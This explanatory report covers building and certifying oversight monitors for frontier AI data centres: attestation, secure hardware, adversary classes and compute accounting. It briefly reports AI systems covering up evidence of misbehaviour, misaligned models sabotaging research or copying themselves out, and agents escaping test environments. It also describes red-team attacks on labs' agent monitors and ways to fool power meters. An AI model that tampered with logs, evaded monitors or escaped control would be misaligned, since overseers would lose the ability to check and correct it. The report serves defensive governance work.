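# Building and certifying trustworthy computer systems for the oversight of frontier AI

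## What an oversight system does and what it means to trust a computer

An oversight system is the set of computers and links that record, check, report or block what frontier AI developers run. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Governments have begun to regulate the companies that develop these models, and some researchers hope that rival states will one day make agreements about them. Both regulations and agreements depend on knowing which models a company trained, how much computing power it used, and which models it is running now. This information is held in data centres that the company owns or rents.

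Suppose a data centre has 10,000 accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic for AI. An outside body has a list of approved models and wants to know whether the data centre ran only those. The equipment used to find out, here called the example monitor, is a fairly simple oversight system. The company that runs the data centre and makes claims about its use is the prover, and the outside body that checks those claims is the verifier. Both have to rely on the monitor, and neither has much reason to trust the other with it.

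### What an outside body can find out today

For now, outside bodies mostly depend on documents and data that developers choose to hand over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly accessible products. Some developers give assessors more access, usually under private contracts, and can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

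One of the deepest assessments so far shows what this arrangement can achieve and where its limits are. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and some 15 staff interviews, according to its account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI). In a few cases Anthropic held back relevant information as too sensitive. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and submitted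 a report of roughly 100 pages.

The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. The terms of the work allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the cuts. "I accept that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work," he wrote, but he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a serious reason, but the redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's account,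 and METR in turn relied on data that Anthropic's staff had helped to collect. Nothing suggests that the data were false, but METR had no independent instrument in the data centre to check them against.

The access mattered. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that, as part of the same work, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version. KSL reports METR's finding that the public version understated the acceleration. Parliament has not had the same access. On 4 December, after Anthropic declined to share the unredacted assessment, Liam Byrne (2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

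Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *Article 92*, the official page for the provision on evaluations, it may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (the interface through which other programs use a model) or by other technical means, including source code. The text of the article, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, permits these evaluations only to assess compliance when the information already gathered from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across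 the EU.

These powers give the Commission easier access to the model than to the machines. An evaluator can use an API to query whatever model the provider has connected to it, and source code shows how the provider's software works, but neither would establish what the other 9,000 accelerators were doing on a given day. The Commission also relies on providers to notify it, as they must, when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Staffing is another limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

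### The four jobs

*Verification of Frontier AI*, by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It says that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside checks. It discusses at least one technique for each of the four jobs that an oversight system can do.

- Record: keep an account of what ran, in a form that nobody can quietly change later. The board's instance is an audit trail that is difficult to falsify. The example monitor would write down, for every job, the time, the accelerators involved and a fingerprint of the model.
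- Check: compare what happened with a rule. Here the board describes a developer and an evaluator who agree on a test program, which then runs on a secret model and a secret set of test questions. Each side learns only the result. The example monitor has an easier check to make, since it only compares fingerprints with the approved list.
- Report: pass the result to someone outside. A developer might notify its government, or an international body, before it trains a highly capable model. The example monitor would send a daily "yes" or "no" and as little else as possible.
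- Block: prevent a job from running. In the board's instance, a company that rents out computing power verifies the developer's notification before it grants access to large-scale compute.

The example monitor is much easier to accept because it reports without blocking anything. A wrong report leads to a dispute between the prover and the verifier, but a wrong block can idle 10,000 accelerators. An attacker who took control of the blocking function could idle them on purpose.

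### One log entry, step by step

A verifier needs a reason to believe a "yes" from a computer in somebody else's building. The basic tools are easier to see in a small example. Suppose a data centre has one machine and two models, an approved model A and an unapproved model B. Every night the machine adds a line to a log, such as "2 March: model A", which the verifier may want to inspect a month later.

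The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any input, from three letters to a model file of several hundred gigabytes, into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Finding a second input that matches a given hash would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. So a verifier who stores the 32-byte hash of model A's file can later recognise the file without keeping a copy.

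A hash handed over in advance works as a commitment. On the night of 2 March the prover sends the verifier the hash of the log line and keeps the line itself. In April the verifier asks for the line, hashes it and compares the two hashes. If the prover has meanwhile changed "model B" to "model A", the hashes differ. Because the log line has only two possible versions, the verifier could hash both on the first night and see which one matched. To prevent this, the prover adds a long random number to the line before hashing and reveals the number only when it reveals the line.

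This commitment protects the line from later changes, but it doesn't ensure that the line was true when it was written. A prover who ran model B but wrote "model A" can still make a valid commitment to that false line.

A digital signature also identifies the source of the log line. The signer has two linked keys, a private key for making signatures and a public key that anybody can use to check them. If the log line has a valid signature, the holder of the private key signed exactly that line, and nobody has altered it since. But if the prover holds the private key, the verifier learns only that the prover made the claim, not whether it is true.

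So the key has to go where the prover cannot reach it. With attestation, the manufacturer puts a private key inside the processor. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the program it loads and signs the hash. Suppose this program loads the models, hashes each model file and writes the log. The verifier has read the program's code and knows its hash, so it can tell whether the machine started that program or one that writes "model A" every night. The program can also create a key for signing the log lines, and the processor can include the public half of that key in its signed statement, so the verifier can check that the lines came from that program.

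A prover with administrator rights might still edit the program's memory once it is running. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor meant to prevent this by shielding a program and its data from the machine's operator. It can also keep each party's secrets from the other, which makes possible the joint test described above, with a secret model and secret questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this confidentiality is unlikely to hold against every state-level attacker.

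The verifier now has to believe that the processor hashes and signs correctly, that its shielding holds, that the logging program has no serious bugs, and that the manufacturer kept no copy of the private key. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The rest of the machine's software can be faulty or hostile without making the log false, although it can crash the machine and leave a gap in the log. Engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small because somebody has to examine all of it.

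The root of trust is the component whose correctness the verifier assumes and from which it derives trust in the rest. Here it is the processor's built-in key, together with the circuits that take the first hash. No lower layer checks them, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer or on people who have inspected the manufacturer's work.

"Trusted" therefore has a narrow meaning in this field. To trust a component is to depend on it such that its failure would break the claim. A component that deserves that trust is called trustworthy. A designer can make a computer more trusted by giving it more to do, but needs evidence to make it more trustworthy.

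### Features and assurance

Assurance is the strength of the evidence that a system does what its makers claim. Two companies might sell logging machines with identical data sheets listing signed logs, attestation and encrypted memory. If one company offers only the data sheet, while the other also offers its source code, a machine-checked proof that the logging program meets its specification, and the results of an independent laboratory's six-month attempt to break the product, the second machine has higher assurance. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product met stated requirements in an evaluation, so its value depends on how much assurance the evaluation demanded.

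Monitoring inside AI companies shows the gap between the two. OpenAI and Anthropic both have systems that watch the AI agents working for them. During 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system, and METR later did the same at OpenAI with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Each exercise found several new vulnerabilities. The monitoring features were already in place, but three weeks' work by one or two people showed that the evidence for them was weaker than it could have been.

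Brundage and colleagues apply the same idea to audits of whole companies. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditors take for granted. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but at the highest they could rule out materially significant deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A verifier who suspects that the prover might cheat needs something close to the fourth level, and the example monitor is one way to supply part of it.

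### Why ordinary IT security is not enough

An oversight system needs more than ordinary computer security because the attacker may be the machine's owner. Firewalls, passwords and malware scanners protect the owner from outsiders, and their designers assume that the owner wants them to work. In the example monitor, the owner is the prover, one of the parties under examination. The prover holds the administrator passwords and the keys to the building. It can open the cabinet at night, replace a circuit board, or feed the monitor a false copy of the data centre's traffic, and it has months to practise.

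The prover also has reason to distrust the verifier. The prover's model files may have been very expensive to develop, and a rival government that is allowed to install a device next to them may want to copy them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. An honest verifier can also lose information through carelessness or bad luck. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

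The AI models being overseen may also interfere with the oversight system. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that observe them as security-critical infrastructure. If an AI agent could edit a monitor's logs, the monitor would be of little use to the prover or the verifier.

All this is harder between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that the hardware and software would have to detect and respond to tampering, that several countries would have to audit both for hidden backdoors, and that the supply chain would have to be secured so that chips can't be smuggled or altered before installation. A conventional security team can choose its own supplier, but here the prover and the verifier need to accept the same supplier or find a design in which the choice matters less.

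### Where the ideas come from

Engineers have worked on parts of this problem for decades. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading computers that handle classified information. Its top class required formal methods of design and verification. From the 1990s American and Russian specialists, who had to design for mutual distrust, worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on "information barriers" for inspecting nuclear material from weapons. A detector measures the object, a computer compares the secret measurement with an agreed value, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. The inspector has to trust that the light is correct, and the host has to trust that no other information gets out. The Trustless Computing proposals later applied a similar aim to general computing, with certification for systems whose users need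 not trust any single supplier or state. By 2020 researchers were proposing ways for AI developers to make claims that outsiders could verify. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published five security levels for protecting AI models from theft, and other researchers proposed building guarantees into AI chips that could prove or enforce how their owners use them. Experts disagree widely on whether such hardware can serve states that distrust each other. The estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, to total impossibility.

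## Setting the requirements and naming the adversaries

How hard a monitor is to build depends on what it has to do and which adversaries it has to withstand, so it makes sense to write both down before choosing hardware. "Use trusted execution environments" is a poor first requirement because it names a technology without saying what it is for. A better one for the example monitor is that it can determine whether these 10,000 accelerators ran only models on the approved list in the last 24 hours.

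Even that sentence leaves some decisions open. The prover and the verifier have to agree whether "run" includes training a new model or only using a finished one, whether a physics simulation with no AI model in it counts as a breach, and whether an approved model stays approved after a little extra training. If they compare hashes, the altered file no longer matches the list, and the developer must apply again. Checking models against the list doesn't show that the list itself is a good one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing rules that actually reduce risk as a separate and unsolved problem.

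### What goes out and what stays in

The daily report needs three possible values: yes, no and no result. With only yes and no, a failure such as a power cut would have to be reported as either compliance or a breach.

The verifier also needs commitments to the underlying records, so that it can request checks on some of them later. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, argues that totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model, are too coarse for rules of this kind, and calls for evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model. This is true for the example monitor, because an approved and an unapproved model of the same size use the same number of operations.

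The monitor must never reveal the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the developer's code or training data, or what customers typed and received. Timestamps could also leak information, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Cankaya therefore keeps timestamps out of the data his monitoring devices send, and the prover and the verifier each record when a hash arrives instead.

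Even yes-or-no answers can leak information. Each answer is one bit, so a year of daily reports carries 365 bits. That is far too few to leak a one-terabyte model file, which holds 8 trillion bits, but enough for a 256-bit encryption key. A device built by a dishonest verifier could try to send a key by faking faults on chosen days. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on the number of faults, beyond which the prover may treat them as suspicious.

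### Five properties

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checks on the computing that a prover declares and a search for computing that it does not declare. For the example monitor, this gives three properties, and a failure of any one can produce a false "yes". Accuracy fails if the log names model A when the machine ran model B. Adherence to the rule fails if the log correctly names model B but the monitor passes it anyway, perhaps because somebody altered the approved list. Completeness fails if the log is right about 9,900 accelerators but omits the other 100.

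A verifier can test a log's accuracy by re-running a logged job and comparing the outputs, but AI models often give slightly different outputs to the same input, and a cheater can blame a mismatch on this apparent randomness. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a verifier can reproduce the outputs of modern software for running models bit for bit if it knows the hardware, the software versions, the weights, how the work was spread over the chips, and how many requests the machine processed together. Most of these stay fixed, but the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment, so the monitor has to record it for every job.

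Confidentiality is the fourth property, and it depends on knowing what software is running. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that a program can destroy confidentiality by sending its data to another server, without breaking any of the chip's encryption. The prover therefore has as much reason as the verifier to read the monitor's code.

The fifth property is availability. The report has to arrive every day, and a broken monitor must not stop the data centre. This conflicts with the other properties, because a monitor that returns "no result" at the slightest doubt will rarely be wrong but will give the verifier little information. Such a monitor also gives a dishonest prover a reason to cause faults, unless a missing report has consequences.

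### The adversaries

The operator, the prover in the example, has the most access because it owns the machines and chooses the jobs. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies work together to cheat. He adds that an operator can secretly rehearse attacks on a replica of the monitor and will use only those that worked reliably.

The verifier also counts as an adversary, because its equipment sits on the prover's cables, its inspectors walk through the building, and it chooses which records to examine. A dishonest verifier could try to get secrets out over the fibre that carries its reports, through stray signals such as radio emissions, or by recruiting guards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements for both sides. The prover must not be able to hide significant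 amounts of information in the monitored traffic, and the verifier receives only hashes, which the prover can check.

A foreign state outside the arrangement has no lawful access, so it has to work through networks, intercepted communications, suppliers and recruited staff. It may want the weights, or to forge a "no" and wreck an agreement between two of its rivals. The prover's home state can be a more difficult opponent. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) deals mainly with foreign thieves, but it warns that companies will find protection much harder where intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

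The chip supplier had access to the hardware before anyone else. Gloria Z explains that a verifier checking an attestation relies on a chain of certificates ending with the supplier, and without it knows only that some key signed the hash. A supplier that kept copies of the keys, or a government that forced it to hand them over, could sign a false statement about any machine.

An insider is a person with legitimate access at any of these organisations, such as an administrator, an inspector or one of the supplier's engineers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research secrets, reports that experts at its workshop consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category of threat. This category includes bribery and recruitment, but also employees who talk too much. Insiders can also help the verifier,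 and Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among their six layers of verification.

The AI model runs on the accelerators that the monitor watches, and AI agents may hold administrator rights on the servers around those accelerators. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) class misaligned or compromised models as a distinct insider threat, because they may sabotage research or copy themselves out. Their first draft has no measures specific to this threat, though they expect defences against states to cover much of it. In 2026 developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments. The example monitor's designers must therefore assume that an agent may try to change the log, even if no one at the prover wants it to.

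### How strong an attacker, and how strong a defence

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level to match each.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 person, several days | up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | 1 person, several weeks | up to $10,000 | SL2 |
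| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 people, several months | up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups, in standard operations | 100 people, a year | up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years | up to $1 billion | SL5 |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching class of attacker, or at least most of its operations. Under the weaker wording for SL5, one could "plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most such operations. RAND's benchmark calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND's experts disagreed about the top levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being. Thiergart and colleagues want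 developers to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029.

The security level the example monitor needs depends on its use. A company that keeps the log for its own purposes needs SL3, because RAND's SL2 threat model excludes insiders. If the monitor reports to a domestic regulator, the attacker may be the company itself. A company that can fill a data centre with 10,000 accelerators can spend far more than OC3's $1 million budget, so SL4 is the sensible minimum. A monitor used between rival states needs SL5. So does any version that can block jobs, even one used domestically, because a foreign state would want to control it.

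These levels only partly fit the monitor, because RAND wrote them to help the owner of the weights prevent theft. Many of the measures require the owner to guard doors and vet staff. When the owner is the suspect, the attacker classes still show how much effort to expect from an attacker, but someone else has to carry out the measures.

### The covert adversary

No monitor will defeat every attack by an OC5 state, and one may not need to. Cryptographers used to plan for two kinds of opponent, a semi-honest one who follows the rules but snoops and a malicious one who will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell added one in between, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They argued that many companies and governments fit this description because they can't risk the embarrassment.

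The definition includes a deterrence factor, the minimum probability that the other parties detect an attempt to cheat. In the basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens one at random to check whether it was prepared honestly. A party who corrupts one copy is caught half the time, so the factor is 1/2. With ten copies it rises to 9/10. A cheater who isn't caught may learn secrets or falsify the result.

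Cankaya turns this into a rule for AI agreements: cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a hidden project is worth $500 million to a company, and exposure would cost it $2 billion in fines and lost business. Any chance of detection above 25% should deter the company. If exposure would cost only $300 million, even certain detection would not.

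Repeated checks help the verifier: with a 10% chance of detection each day, a cheater has only about a 4% chance of going undetected for 30 days. This calculation assumes that the daily chances are independent, however, and an operator who has perfected a trick on a replica may escape detection every time.

Deterrence also fails when a cheater no longer minds being detected. A state may have decided to leave the agreement anyway, or a developer may expect a lead so large that no later penalty could undo it. Detection then serves only as a warning, which is more valuable the earlier it comes. This is a good reason to report daily rather than yearly.

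Deterrence is also weaker when a cheater can pass off a failed check as a malfunction, so the parties need an agreed way to tell faults from cheating. *Calling Out Cheaters* proposes a partial remedy, a form of the Aumann and Lindell method in which the honest party obtains a certificate that proves the cheating to outsiders and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. A small chance of public proof may deter more than a larger chance of a private accusation.

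The covert model is much less useful for confidentiality, because a verifier who copies the weights still has them after the prover finds out. The monitor can therefore rely partly on deterrence to keep the operator honest, but it has to prevent leaks outright.

### How much hidden computing matters

Completeness needs a numerical threshold, because no monitor will account for every operation. Suppose the prover hides 1% of the data centre, which is 100 accelerators, and each does 10^15 operations a second, about three times the peak rate for 16-bit numbers of NVIDIA's A100, a chip from 2020. Together they would do 10^17 operations a second and could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

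| Hidden share of capacity | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 years | 32 years | 317 years |
| 1% | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 5.9% | 20 days | 196 days | 5.4 years |
| 41% | 3 days | 28 days | 282 days |

The last column matches a former US rule that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A 1% gap in one data centre hardly matters for that threshold, but it matters a great deal for one of 10^24. If the prover could secretly combine the hidden 1% from ten such data centres, the times would fall to a tenth. In practice the times would be longer because chips run below their peak rate, but newer, faster chips would shorten them.

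The two larger shares come from *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which used measurements on A100s to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule the researchers built to fool the meter hid at least 41%. When they gave the verifier the most extra information and control, the worst case fell to 5.9%. If these results carry over to a whole data centre, a power meter alone can't meet a 1% requirement.

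A hidden share of 1% may be too much for the example monitor, since its rule covers running models as well as training them. RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes. A hundred accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each hold 8 terabytes, so a prover could run an unapproved frontier model on them from the first day, without the 116-day wait. Baker and colleagues aim only at uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly because small violations may disappear in statistical noise. Random sampling of the log would not find the hidden accelerators either, because they leave no entries in it.

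A limit of 0.1%, or ten accelerators, is a more suitable target. Ten A100s have 0.8 terabytes of memory, too little for a model of several terabytes, though newer chips have more and developers can compress models.

### The requirement list

The prover and the verifier would negotiate the figures below, but any design for the example monitor should be able to meet requirements of this kind.

1. Report: every day the monitor reports yes, no or no result to the question whether the 10,000 accelerators ran only approved models in the previous 24 hours.
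2. Accuracy: for every job, the log holds the model's hash, the accelerators, the times and everything a verifier needs to re-run the job and get identical output. Nobody can change an entry unnoticed.
3. Adherence: the monitor compares each model with a list that both parties have signed, and changing the list takes both signatures.
4. Completeness: on any day, work missing from the log stays below 0.1% of the data centre's capacity.
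5. Confidentiality: only the daily answer and commitments reach the verifier. Weights, code, training data, customer data and job schedules stay inside, and the prover can inspect everything that goes out.
6. Availability: a broken monitor never stops a job. A missing report counts as no result and never as yes, and more than ten such days a year trigger an inspection.
7. No control: the monitor has no means of blocking, slowing or altering a job.
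8. Adversaries: the monitor withstands OC4 attackers when it reports to a domestic regulator and OC5 attackers when it reports to a rival state. In both cases they include the operator, the verifier, insiders and AI agents.
9. Suppliers: no single company or state can produce a false yes or extract a secret on its own.
10. Disputes: when a check fails, the evidence can convince a third party, and neither side can forge it.
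11. Practicality: the monitor fits existing accelerators, takes months at most to install, and costs less than 1% of the hardware it watches. Cankaya suggests similar limits.
12. Assumptions: guards and inspectors control access to the building. Finding secret data centres elsewhere, and deciding which models deserve approval, are other people's jobs.

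## Choosing where the trusted part goes

The requirement list specifies what the example monitor must report but not which component gathers the evidence. A designer can use security features that the processors and accelerators already have, add a dedicated guarantee processor beside or inside each accelerator, put devices on the cables around the machines, or set up a separate inspection computer that re-runs samples of the work. A component closer to the arithmetic can record more, but it also depends on more of the prover's hardware.

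Most modern server processors, and some accelerators, can already sign a statement about the software loaded on them. Baker and colleagues expect such built-in features to give the clearest view of a chip's work, because every other method has to infer it from outside. They also consider these features the hardest to trust, because the same chip does the work and reports on it, and because manufacturers may have to delay the chip or make it slower to improve its security. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Updates can fix some flaws, but removing a flaw in the circuits means replacing the chip. At the $30,000 per accelerator that Baker and colleagues assume, replacing all 10,000 in the example data centre would cost $300 million.

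A device on the cables can be much simpler and can come from a supplier that both parties accept, but reaching the right cables is difficult. Baker and colleagues note that tapping every link between accelerators would mean redesigning proprietary parts, some of which share a package with the chip. Cankaya and colleagues instead place their gateway at the uplink, where the cluster connects to the outside world. This takes far fewer devices but leaves traffic between accelerators unrecorded. Sensors for power or electric current also work from outside, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this approach with measurements from an NVIDIA H200 accelerator.

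The inspection computer re-runs randomly chosen jobs from the log without touching the prover's accelerators. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and secures the machines, and the prover controls what leaves the room. Sampling is efficient. If 1% of the log entries are false, 300 random re-runs have a 95% chance of including at least one, and if 0.1% are false, 3,000 re-runs have the same chance. Another component still has to look for jobs missing from the log.

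A cryptographic proof that a computation was correct would need no trusted hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies computational overhead as the obstacle, and contrasts such proofs with trusted execution environments, which are fast but require trust in the chip vendor.

### The guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part study for the British research funding agency ARIA, contains the most detailed proposal for a new trusted component. Each accelerator and its memory would be sealed in a secure enclosure with a small guarantee processor, whose open-source design anyone could examine. This processor would check the accelerator's work on the spot and sign a short statement, such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train", without revealing the details. If somebody broke into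 the enclosure, a circuit separate from the guarantee processor would wipe the signing key and other secrets, and could also destroy the accelerator. The separation is meant to stop anyone triggering the circuit remotely.

The position of the guarantee processor matters as much as its design. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour an interlock, a component through which all data and instructions must pass to reach the accelerator. An attacker can feed a false copy of the traffic to a device that only monitors it, but the accelerator has to work with whatever the interlock lets through. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only chosen machines can read it, which lets the guarantee processor determine which machines are working together. The interlock's design depends little on the accelerator's internals, so it could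 fit several makes of chip.

An interlock has to keep up with the traffic. NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022, exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring accelerators and 128 with the rest of the server and the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these flows would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's.

Petrie and Aarne's preferred compromise is to put the trusted part in the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the wider network. Data centre operators can already replace this card with another company's, and Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary. However, in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, 72 accelerators exchange data through separate switches, so that traffic would not pass through the network card. The card could read the accelerators' memory to compensate, but Petrie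 and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might falsify those readings.

The guarantee processor also needs a record of what the accelerator computed. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most valuable to develop, the developer's software declares each operation as it happens, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random part of the result. They suggest giving it enough computing power to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's work. The declarations would amount to roughly 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, or 100 megabytes a second (8.6 terabytes a day) for the example data centre, so the processors would have to summarise them locally.

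Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to add these functions to accelerators.

| Route | What changes | Time to deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A checking program runs in a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor | Shortest | Probably too weak against a sophisticated attacker with physical access; can document work but not prevent other software from running |
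| Firmware (the low-level code inside components) | Processors already on the accelerator or its cards take on the checks | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Better than software, because the chip accepts only signed code, but physical attacks can defeat that check and outsiders can't easily audit a proprietary chip |
| Retrofitted hardware | A new card or replacement part, inside an added enclosure | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Open to audit, but easier to separate from the accelerator, so much depends on the enclosure |
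| Integrated hardware | New circuits in the accelerator or on its board | 3.7–7.9 years | Strongest, with the best access to data |

The longest estimate adds one to four years for putting the circuits in all leading designs to 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier work, counted from when manufacturers begin. If they had begun in April 2025, when the study appeared, the change would have been complete between late 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, which only the quicker routes could have met. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack.

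Petrie and Aarne propose an independent project, costing $10 million to $100 million, to build a working version that suits today's leading accelerators. Their labour estimates for the enclosure, the processor, the record of operations and the automatic checks add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding integration.

### Counting operations across many accelerators

Suppose a rule limits the number of operations used to train one model. Each accelerator can count only the operations it performs itself, and a developer could present one long training run as several unrelated ones. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching to data a record of its history.

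1. Every accelerator restarts, which clears its memory. Its interlock creates a new session ID and sets the count for that ID to zero.
2. The interlock adds the operations that its accelerator performs, using the chip's own counters, the program code or power measurements.
3. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session ID it knows and the count for each.
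4. The receiving interlock adds any new IDs to its own log. If it already has an ID, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
5. When data leaves the system, it carries a signed certificate with the full log, and the sum of the counts is the total.

Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log then lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. With a single running total, A would have added B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and got 5,000. The log takes only about 28 bytes per accelerator, or about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators and 280 kilobytes for the 10,000 in the example.

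A cheater's best way around a limit on training runs is to bring in data from outside. They could disguise a half-trained model from an earlier run as training text, hiding the computation already used to train it. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect incoming data and sign its hash, or the interlocks could admit only data whose hash was recorded long enough ago. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or more than two years. The interlocks could admit small amounts of unexplained data freely as long as they kept a running total.

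The method still misses some computation. An accelerator might discard thousands of failed practice answers and pass on only the good ones, and the operations used on the failures might be left out of the final total. Petrie and colleagues also point out that a developer could train several models under the limit and combine them into a larger system.

The example monitor can't determine from a count which models ran, but the same signed records could include each model's hash. If the records for approved models and idle time add up to the full capacity of the 10,000 accelerators, there was no capacity left to run anything else. Petrie and colleagues, following Baker and colleagues, call this compute accounting.

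### Changing the rules without giving one party control

A guarantee processor needs updates, because developers change their methods and researchers find bugs. Phones and laptops accept an update if the manufacturer has signed it. Petrie and Aarne replace the manufacturer with a group. The processor hashes the new firmware, checks the signatures, and installs the update only if at least *k* of the *n* members on an agreed list have signed. If five states share control and four must sign, no state can impose or block an update alone, but any two can block it together. The group could require more signatures for a complete replacement than for a small adjustment within an agreed range. An update can also change the list of signers, and such a change deserves the strictest threshold.

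If the system only reports, operators can be left to choose whether to install an update, because each signed report identifies the rules it was checked against. If the system enforces rules, an operator could keep the old version to avoid a change, so updates have to be compulsory. Petrie and Aarne propose a licence that expires, for example after three months, and specifies the oldest version allowed. The accelerator stops without a valid licence, so the group that issues licences can shut down a data centre by refusing to renew them. If every member has to sign each licence, any one member can shut it down alone.

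A permanent set of allowed uses, such as small clusters, would limit this power. Petrie and colleagues warn that nobody could reliably fix a loophole in the set later, because operators could decline the fix.

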